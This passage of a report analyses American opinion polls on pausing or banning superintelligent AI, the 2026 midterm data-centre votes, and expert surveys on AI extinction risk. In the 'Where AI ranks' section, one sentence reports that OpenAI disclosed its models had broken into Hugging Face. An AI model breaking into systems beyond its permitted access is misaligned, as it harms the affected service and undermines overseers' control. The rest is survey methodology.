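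Quinnipiac also let people choose a slowdown that month, and 30% chose to stop development until safety could be evaluated. Politico offered only a pause or continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Some people who wanted a slowdown probably chose the pause in Politico's poll because it was the closest option. If so, the 18-point difference between the polls comes more from the missing option than from disagreement about AI, although the pollsters also described the halt in different words.

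### Which ban, and on what?

Saying what would end a ban can make it much more popular. In FLI's 2025 survey, opposition to superhuman AI was 30%, or 64% counting people who would allow the technology once it was safe. Quinnipiac's 30% and CBS News's "very few" may differ for the same reason, since only Quinnipiac described a temporary halt.

The name of the technology seems to matter less, since in FLI's survey, opposition to superhuman AI was only seven points higher than opposition to expert-level AI. But FLI defined both technologies for its respondents, and the gap could be larger in polls that don't define them.

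Results can differ widely even within a single survey when several of these details change at once. The AI Policy Institute also asked whether companies should refrain from building AI "smarter than humans" until they could demonstrate control over it. This proposal is close to the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, and 82% agreed with it, compared with the 21% who chose the ban over standards. But the question about smarter-than-human AI named a more alarming technology, left out the word "illegal" and offered no alternative. There is no way to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

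Other questions combine two or more proposals but allow only one answer. Data for Progress, for example, asked about a pause and a permanent ban together. One of the AI Policy Institute's statements, which 84% of voters agreed with, combined a claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI with a demand that Congress address it. A voter who wanted Congress to look into the matter but doubted that the risk was serious had no way to say so. The institute's guardrails for data centres also combined safety rules with worker retraining, which may have attracted people who care about jobs and have no opinion on AI safety.

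None of these pollsters asked about each part separately, so there is no way to know how much combining them raised or lowered support. Combining can lower support as well as raise it, because an unpopular part can reduce support for a popular one.

### Arguments for and against

In several polls, mentioning China did not sharply reduce support for restricting AI, though people often expect it to. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten registered voters in December 2025 favoured a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In September 2026, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that 73% chose safety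 and 23% chose staying ahead.

Mentioning that slower progress would delay breakthroughs didn't change many minds either. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a poll in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted quick development, even if that led to mistakes.

But all three questions made caution an easy choice. Few people want AI that is unsafe or full of mistakes, and a careful approach doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI. Politico asked about an actual pause, set against large benefits for humanity, and found 48% in favour.

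The argument about China may have more effect on specific policies. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, after telling them that such agreements could slow America down while China continued without restrictions. Support was 55% and opposition 26%, the lowest support and highest opposition among the proposals that voters could simply support or oppose. But voters also read that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies, which could have reduced support just as much.

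The AI Policy Institute states that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Many questions in the survey did, but the ones that compared standards, a ban and no regulation did not mention China, delayed medical treatments or lost economic growth. The ban therefore got its 63% in a question that did not show voters the usual objections to it.

A University of Maryland survey asked people for their view only after they had read briefings and judged how convincing they found arguments for and against a proposal. Experts on each side had checked that the briefings were accurate and that the arguments were the strongest available. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the survey, which polled 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August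 2025.

One of the proposals was a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including that enemies who kept such weapons would gain an advantage. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments for it convincing, including the risk of the weapons getting out of control. In the end, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty and an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally in favour.

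So a large majority supported banning one use of AI even just after considering that rivals might ignore the ban. Support had been higher in March 2024, at 81%, but the researchers don't establish why it fell. They also had no comparison group that answered without reading the arguments, so it is impossible to tell whether the arguments raised or lowered support.

Autonomous weapons are probably easier to oppose than superintelligence. Respondents read the argument that the weapons might reduce civilian casualties, but nobody expects the weapons to cure diseases, as some people expect superintelligence to do. Respondents also had no option to regulate the weapons instead of banning them. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that such an option could have reduced support for the treaty considerably.

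### People who are unsure, and people who agree

Pollsters get different results depending on whether they let people say they don't know. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in a February survey, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". Other polls on the pace of AI left few people undecided. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that in January, about 60% of registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly and about 30% said the pace was right. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, the figures were 64% and 27%.

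The share saying "too fast" was almost the same in all three polls. "About right" was eight to eleven points higher where few people were undecided, which suggests that people without a firm view choose the most neutral answer. A choice between pausing and continuing has no neutral answer, so people who would otherwise say "don't know" must pick a side or skip the question.

In Politico's poll, 22% didn't know whether they wanted a pause. Leaving them out raises support for a pause from 48% to about 61%. The same calculation raises Data for Progress's figure only from 68% to 73%, because few of its voters were undecided. The gap between the two polls therefore narrows from 20 points to about 12.

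The Reuters/Ipsos poll shows how much the share of undecided people can vary within a single survey. In it, 55% said slowing down AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, while almost a third were unsure or didn't answer. When asked to choose between safety and staying ahead, only about 4% didn't pick one. The people who didn't take a side on a slowdown evidently had a view on safety, but many of them hadn't decided what it meant for the pace of development.

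Some people also tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, perhaps to be polite or to finish the survey quickly. This tendency, called acquiescence, makes polls that ask people to agree or disagree hard to compare with polls that ask them to choose between options. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed with statements about keeping AI under control, between 82% and 86% agreed with each one, a larger share than chose any option in its forced-choice questions.

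FLI's 64% came from a question that offered several answers. The AI Policy Institute instead asked people whether they agreed with a similar statement about smarter-than-human AI, and 82% did, 18 points more. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, probably explains only part of this difference, since the surveys took place eight months apart and sampled different populations.

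The Maryland survey may show some of the same tendency. Each argument against the weapons treaty convinced at least 60% of respondents, and each argument for it convinced at least 74%, so at least a third must have been convinced by both sides. They may have been open-minded or inclined to say yes. Pollsters can distinguish the two by showing a random half of respondents a statement with the opposite meaning. If large majorities agree with both versions, many respondents are agreeing out of habit. The AI Policy Institute did not do this for its statements about control.

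### Who writes the questions

The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation of AI, wrote its own questionnaire and reviewed it internally, so it decided which options voters saw and how attractive each one sounded. The option with required safeguards won all six of the forced choices that the institute highlighted in its report. That result may still be right, since Rutgers also found a clear majority for strict regulation.

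The institute defends its methods by citing a 2023 check, in which it hired YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word and found similar results. This is good evidence that its opt-in panel resembled YouGov's, but it isn't evidence that the wording was neutral, because a slanted question should skew both pollsters' results in the same way.

Question order may also matter, as Fox News warns in the notes to its own polls. If the institute asked its questions in the order it published them, voters had read about bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear attacks, and had been told that losing control of AI was a serious risk, before they reached the question about the ban. This could have made having no regulation look reckless. They would also have answered several questions about safety reviews by then, which may have made standards seem like the normal solution.

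Sponsors also choose which results to emphasise. Campaigners against a ban could use this survey to announce that only 21% of voters want one, while campaigners for a ban could announce that 63% would make more powerful AI illegal. Both claims would be accurate but would mislead anyone who didn't know what the alternative was. The institute published the full wording, so readers can check such claims.

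### Could people want both?

Supporters of a ban can reasonably object that governments can adopt both a ban and safety standards, and that the question behind the 66% figure made people reject one to express a preference for the other. The Sanders-Casar bill provides for safety rules, and guardrails could replace the temporary ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey once research had shown that more powerful systems were safe.

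There is evidence that many people do want both. In the survey where 64% supported an immediate pause, the Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, so more than a third must have supported both.

Some supporters of the pause may have seen it as a first step towards regulated development, and others may have approved of anything that sounded cautious. So it would be a mistake to count everyone who chose standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey as an opponent of a ban.

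The most relevant comparison depends on the decision politicians face. In a final vote on a ban, members of Congress would choose between the bill and existing law, so voters' preference for a ban over no regulation would matter more than their preference for standards over a ban. Existing law is not quite the same as no regulation, though, because some states have their own rules and the federal government tests some advanced models under agreements with their developers. While a committee is still drafting a bill, its members can replace a ban with standards, the option most voters preferred. Pollsters could find out how many people want both by offering standards, a ban, both or neither.

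## How much does the issue matter to voters?

Most Americans worry about AI, but very few name it as their top issue. In the elections of 3 November 2026, more than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major or crucial factor in their choice. Most people who oppose data centres object to their effects on water, energy and the neighbourhood, so the exit poll result is weak evidence of how many voters care about superintelligence.

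Salience is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues. A voter can want a ban on superintelligence and still choose between candidates based on food prices. If most supporters of a ban vote that way, politicians lose few votes by ignoring the issue.

### Where AI ranks

In July 2026 Pew asked registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named an economic issue, 9% government ethics and reform, and 7% immigration. Fewer than 4% named AI. Voters answered in their own words, so the result can't be explained by AI missing from a list of options. But Pew finished its interviews on 12 July, before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face and before Sanders and Casar announced their bill.

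AI did not top the list after those events either. In late October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters around election day, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

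Senior congressional staff had not expected AI to be a top issue for voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), which surveyed them in April, asked which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI and data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

AI looks much more important when pollsters ask about each issue separately. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives the same total, 56%, but describes the subject as "AI and data centers", so it isn't clear how much voters were thinking about AI itself.

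Voters could call any number of issues major, and about nine in ten said this of the cost of living and of government corruption (CBS News, 2026). When they had to pick the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The 56% figure therefore shows that many voters had data centres in mind, but not that the issue decided their votes. The 23% who called data centres crucial are a better estimate of how many people might vote on the issue, though some of them presumably called several other issues crucial too.

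The AP-NORC poll of October 2026 has a similar limitation, because respondents didn't have to give up one aim for another. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, the Los Angeles Times reports. That is strong support for the aim behind a ban, but about as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of the environment and economic growth. Around half said it of technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

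Even people who worry about AI are often worried about something other than superintelligence. A Minnesota truck driver in the poll said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, although he also mentioned the film *Terminator*. A teacher in Utah was most worried about children.

### Do people have settled opinions about a ban?

Some people who answer a poll about superintelligence may have had no opinion until the pollster asked. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". In the 1950s, researchers interviewed the same Americans several times, two years apart, about policies such as the government's role in housing and electric power. Converse reported in 1964 that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with about 10 in 20 if everyone had tossed a coin each time.

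He suggested that a minority held firm views and the rest answered almost at random. In a simple version of that model, a share *s* of people always give the same answer and everyone else tosses a coin, so the share who give the same answer twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

For 13 in 20, or 65%, *s* is 30%, which on that reading means seven in ten people had no real opinion on the question. Other researchers thought this conclusion too harsh. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions, which people with real opinions could understand differently each time.

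To test whether Converse's finding applies to a ban on superintelligence, pollsters would have to ask the same people the same question months apart. There appears to be no published poll of this kind on a ban. The two 2023 polls that found 63% support don't show whether individuals' opinions were stable, because they surveyed different people. Random changes of mind cancel out in a large sample, so total support can stay the same while many people switch sides.

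Voters' opinions about a ban may be weak. Pollsters have published little about how many people had heard of superintelligence, or of a proposal to ban it, before being polled. The nearest evidence is about AI "hallucination", a more familiar term. In October 2025, two weeks before the Statement on Superintelligence, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison surveyed 2,519 adults. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up, and 40% said they knew what this meant. Fewer people had probably heard of superintelligence at that time, because it doesn't exist yet, whereas chatbot users come across hallucinations themselves.

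Many people also took no side. When Eom and colleagues asked whether it was wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, 27% agreed, 50% disagreed and 24% neither agreed nor disagreed. Asked whether it would be irresponsible not to create AI, 31% were neutral. In Politico's poll, 22% didn't know whether they wanted a pause. These results suggest that between a fifth and a third of Americans have no firm view on whether AI development should go ahead.

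But a neutral answer can also come from someone who has thought about the question and sees both sides. In the Wisconsin survey, 70% expected AI to have unintended harmful outcomes and 52% expected unintended valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both. People with mixed views may give different answers on different days, depending on which side they have just been thinking about, and their answers would look random in Converse's data.

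Random answers also can't easily produce a large majority. If 63% of a sample supported a ban and half of the sample had tossed a coin, the coin-tossers would account for about 25 of the 63 points. The other 38 would come from the half with real opinions, 76% of whom would support the ban. Guessing would therefore have made the ban look less popular than it is among people who have a view. This argument is weaker if guessers tend to agree with any statement or choose whichever option sounds more cautious.

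Poll results differ widely mainly because pollsters offer different alternatives, so the differences don't prove that respondents have no real opinion. The general wish for caution is probably real, since it appears in polls with very different wording. Views on whether a permanent ban is better than a temporary one or strict standards are probably much less settled, because few people have had any reason to choose between them.

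### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Democrats and Republicans disagree about the speed of AI development, but neither party has won the public's trust on it. In the AP-NORC poll, where 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

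Pew had found much the same in July, when Daniller and colleagues asked people which party they agreed with on twelve policy areas. On AI, 22% chose the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither. The next highest figure for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit. On abortion, where the parties have held opposing positions for decades, it was 24%.

Two-thirds of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but this may reflect their opinion of Trump in general rather than of his opposition to slowing AI down. In Pew's July survey, 64% of adults disapproved of his overall performance.

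The gap between the parties varies with the question. It is moderate in surveys about data centres, including a March 2026 Gallup poll (*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*) and an August survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026).

| Survey and date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
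|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, October 2025 (Eom and colleagues) | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| Wisconsin, October 2025 (Eom and colleagues) | Support federal funding for AI research | 54% | 45% |
| Gallup, March 2026 (Gallup) | Strongly oppose a data centre in their area | 56% | 39% |
| Researchers' survey, August 2026 (Talking Points Memo) | Oppose data centres in their community | 76% | 52% |
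| AP-NORC, October 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

In October 2025, Democrats and Republicans saw almost the same level of risk in AI, and Democrats were more supportive of public funding for AI research. In all the later surveys, Democrats were more hostile to AI or to data centres. But each survey asked about something different, and a party gap on data centres may reflect older disagreements about the environment, so only repeating the same question could show whether the gap is growing.

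The parties' leaders have moved further apart than their voters. Trump backed data centres throughout the campaign and said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have one, while many Democratic candidates campaigned against them. Voters often adopt the position of their party's leaders on unfamiliar issues, so Republican support for restrictions could fall if the leaders stay divided. But several Republican politicians moved towards the public's position. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the centre of AI development, but later said the state would stop issuing permits for data centres.

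In the Wisconsin survey, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. The AP-NORC poll also found greater concern among the young a year later. The youngest adults have limited influence on elections, however. Only about one in ten voters in the midterms was under 30, according to the AP survey.

### The midterm elections

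On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and voters in ten states considered local measures on data centres. Engadget reported an early count of 33 restrictive measures passing out of 45, with more still to be counted. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) later put the total at 41 measures, with voters choosing new restrictions in 40.

Other totals differ because their compilers counted different things. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, covered all of 2026 and found that 46 of 47 decided measures favoured tighter limits. The industry's only win in any of these counts was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings on large industrial projects.

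Many of the successful measures on data centers were narrower than the bans or halts to all planned construction described in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The most common kind limited a facility's power demand, typically to 25 megawatts, and others required public consent or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days. Some measures did fit the article's description, including bans in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, which passed with 76% and 77% of the vote.

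About 266,000 people voted on the local moratoriums, and 77% of them supported restrictions, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, published by the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. These voters are a tiny part of a national electorate of more than 100 million. Their towns were not typical, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people tend to organise where a local dispute already exists. Despite the wide margins, the polls are a better guide to national opinion. Gallup found that 71% of respondents opposed a data centre in their area.

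#### Candidates who campaigned on data centres

The best-known contest was for the Senate in Ohio. In an advertisement, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Another advertisement blamed Husted for the number of data centers in the state. Husted had voted for tax breaks for data center developers, and his own party's Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was hurting him. Brown won 50% to 45.1%, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

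In Texas, which had not had a Democratic governor for 31 years, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centres, attacked Abbott's late change of position and beat him. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 successful candidates for Congress who supported a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from the other party.

That count doesn't show whether the promise helped, because it leaves out the losing candidates who made the same promise. Democrats did well across the country, so many candidates would have won while holding almost any position that was common in the party. CBS News (2026) interpreted its exit polls as showing that voters were judging Trump and the economy. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University who studies the state's attitudes to data centres, warned against drawing too direct a conclusion from the victories.

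The August survey offers somewhat better evidence. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits. But they asked about both at the same time, so the results can't show whether opposition changed anyone's vote. Some people may have turned against data centres because the candidate they already preferred did.

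Republican voters are a clearer example of people who didn't act on their view when choosing a candidate. Most opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Local measures let them vote against a data centre without voting against their party, which could be one reason the measures did so much better than Democratic candidates.

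### Data centres and superintelligence

Campaigners for a ban can point to the ballot measures as proof that Americans will vote against AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a ban on superintelligence within a day of the election. *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, in Tom's Hardware, cautioned that the backlash was also about utility bills and noise.

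The reasons opponents give support this caution. When Gallup asked them in April 2026 to explain their position in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. About a fifth each mentioned the local quality of life and costs such as higher utility bills, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the few remaining answers were about AI itself. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. That 13% covers distrust of AI in general, and one of these respondents asked for better regulation and proof of safety, so the share thinking of superintelligence was probably smaller.

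Americans often object to large industrial sites near their homes. In Gallup's March poll, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area and 71% opposed a data centre. Distrust of AI may explain some of the difference, but Gallup didn't test that.

CBS News found that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Votes against data centres are therefore some evidence of a general dislike of AI. They are much weaker evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, because restricting a data centre in one town moves it somewhere else, whereas a national ban would stop the work throughout the country. A resident of Urbana could want superintelligence as soon as possible and still vote against a data centre there. Another might fear superintelligence but welcome a data centre that ran ordinary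 software and paid local taxes.

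## Do AI experts agree with the public?

AI experts only partly agree with the public. In the United States, they distrust the government and AI companies almost as much as the public does, but they expect far more benefit from AI. In a survey that asked both groups about banning AI systems that can feel, 66% of researchers opposed a ban, compared with 41% of the public. None of the expert surveys discussed here asked researchers whether governments should ban superintelligence, so they offer only indirect evidence on that question.

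### Who counts as an expert?

An AI expert can be someone who publishes AI research, works at or runs an AI company, or studies AI policy. These groups give different answers, so a survey's result depends on which groups the pollster invites.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do most jobs as well as a typical human, and estimate the chances of various outcomes for humanity. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave an existential catastrophe a 24% chance on average. The average was 18% among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the most cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association.

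Willingness to reply might explain some of these differences, but the wording can't, because everyone answered the same question. The response rate was 65% in the AGI group, 29% among the most cited authors and 10% among the Greek researchers. Müller and Bostrom had organised the conferences that the first two groups attended, so those people knew who was asking and may have shared their interests.

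Recent surveys also differ in whom they include. Pew surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, drawn from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, some of which covered business, policy or ethics. AI Impacts, a research group, invites people from many countries who have published in leading technical venues. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, has a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

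The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues it samples. This matters because some of these companies' current and former staff have given very high estimates of the danger. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems behave as intended, puts it at more than 10% within a decade.

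But these people chose to speak publicly and may not be typical of their colleagues. Irving also took part in an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which has published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges its sample isn't representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

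Company leaders differ from the wider field mainly on timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts from FRI's panel fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. A legislator who hears only from chief executives will therefore get a more dramatic forecast than one who hears from the panel.

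Even within a single survey, the mix of respondents affects the result. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 63% of the men in Pew's expert sample expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Overall, 56% did, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%.

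### How much danger do researchers see?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher saw a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

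These figures are the researchers' estimates of the risk that humans will either die out or survive but permanently lose control of their future. They are often misquoted as the risk of extinction alone.

The previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers. Their median answer to the same question was 5% and the average was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median then doubled in about a year, while the average rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median would have been lower if slightly fewer had done so.

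AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers well before the incidents and alarming headlines of 2026, so those events can't have influenced them. But only about one in ten of the 19,874 people it invited replied. The 51% who saw at least a 10% risk amount to about 760 people, or 4% of those invited. The true share of researchers who hold that view is probably much higher than 4%, since many people ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to the subject. It could still be well below 51% if worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are.

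Many researchers who see some risk of catastrophe worry more about other things. In the same survey, 83% said AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so about powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the problem that worries many supporters of a ban. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible because someone can take a 10% risk of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about a problem that already exists.

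In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions, were much less worried about AI than AI experts were. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

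The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Well-informed people can thus arrive at estimates more than a hundred times apart. But FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so their estimates don't measure how opinion divides across the field. Skill at forecasting elections or wars may also not carry over to predicting something that has never happened.

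### Do researchers want to slow down?

AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were evenly divided about how fast AI should develop. When asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% since the previous survey. The researchers agreed more on safety research, which 72% wanted to increase.

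By comparison, 63% of American adults in Pew's February 2026 survey said AI was advancing too quickly. Part of this apparently large gap may come from differences between the two surveys, which were more than a year apart. The researchers also came from many countries and chose the pace they found most promising. Some who preferred a slower pace might still oppose a law requiring it.

The most recent evidence is much weaker. In a survey of 103 published AI researchers by the news site Cybernews between 1 and 9 October 2026, nearly 40% said development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping.

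The margin of error on the 40% would be more than nine points even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random. Still, "more than half" is well below the 77% of American adults who chose slowing or stopping in Quinnipiac's September poll. The researchers may be less eager than the public to restrain AI, but the sample is too small to show how much less.

Nearly half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. But 30% thought it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

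### What happens when both groups answer the same questions?

Experts and the public differ most over the benefits of AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and AI experts between August and October. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* shows similar gaps on the economy, where 69% of experts and 21% of the public expected a positive effect, and on medical care, where 84% and 44% did.

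The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked much the same question between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and found a smaller gap. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected a positive effect. The public probably didn't become so much more optimistic in under two years, when other polls found widespread worry. FRI's public panel consists largely of people who had taken an active part in its earlier research, and weighting can't correct for whatever made them interested in forecasting.

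Either the public or experts can look more worried, depending on how the question describes the harm. Pew found that 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought AI was likely to cause major harm to humans. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median probability of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

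Pew's 35% for the public is a share of people, while FRI's 35% is the probability that its public panel gave. An expert could easily expect one accident within 25 years that kills 50 people and still doubt that AI will do major harm to humanity. The public's lower estimate in FRI's survey may reflect doubts about how capable AI will become, rather than trust that it will be safe.

FRI's forecasts about timing fit that explanation. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public's median was 2037. But the public isn't always slower to expect advanced AI. In Pew's survey, 40% of adults thought AI would probably be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought this unlikely. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median American expected AGI within two years.

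Experts also disagree about timing, partly because they define advanced AI differently. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. FRI's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, while 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI already existed. Experts who disagree this much about when a technology will exist will also disagree about how urgently governments need to ban it.

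The public and experts differ little, however, in their trust in regulators. McClain and colleagues found that 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. More than half of each group worried more that regulation wouldn't go far enough than that it would go too far.

Similar shares of experts (55%) and the public (59%) also lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. Experts differed more among themselves, with 60% of those at universities lacking confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those in business.

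| Survey and date | Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August–October 2024 (McClain and colleagues) | AI will have a positive effect on the US | 56% | 17% |
| FRI, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI will have a positive effect on the US | 57.5% | 42% |
| Pew, August–October 2024 (Pew Research Center) | AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| FRI, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Probability of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 (median expert) | 62% | 35% |
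| Pew, August–October 2024 (McClain and colleagues) | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Pew, August–October 2024 (McClain and colleagues) | Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

### A ban on AI that can feel

A survey from May 2024 comes closest to comparing AI experts and the public on a ban. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the responses of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 American adults. The questions were about AI with subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive the world from a point of view and feel things such as pleasure and pain.

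Among researchers, 66% disagreed that governments should ban such systems. The public was divided, with 41% against a ban and 31% in favour. Each person saw only half of the policy statements, so each result is based on fewer people than the full sample, but the 25-point gap in opposition is still far too large to be due to chance.

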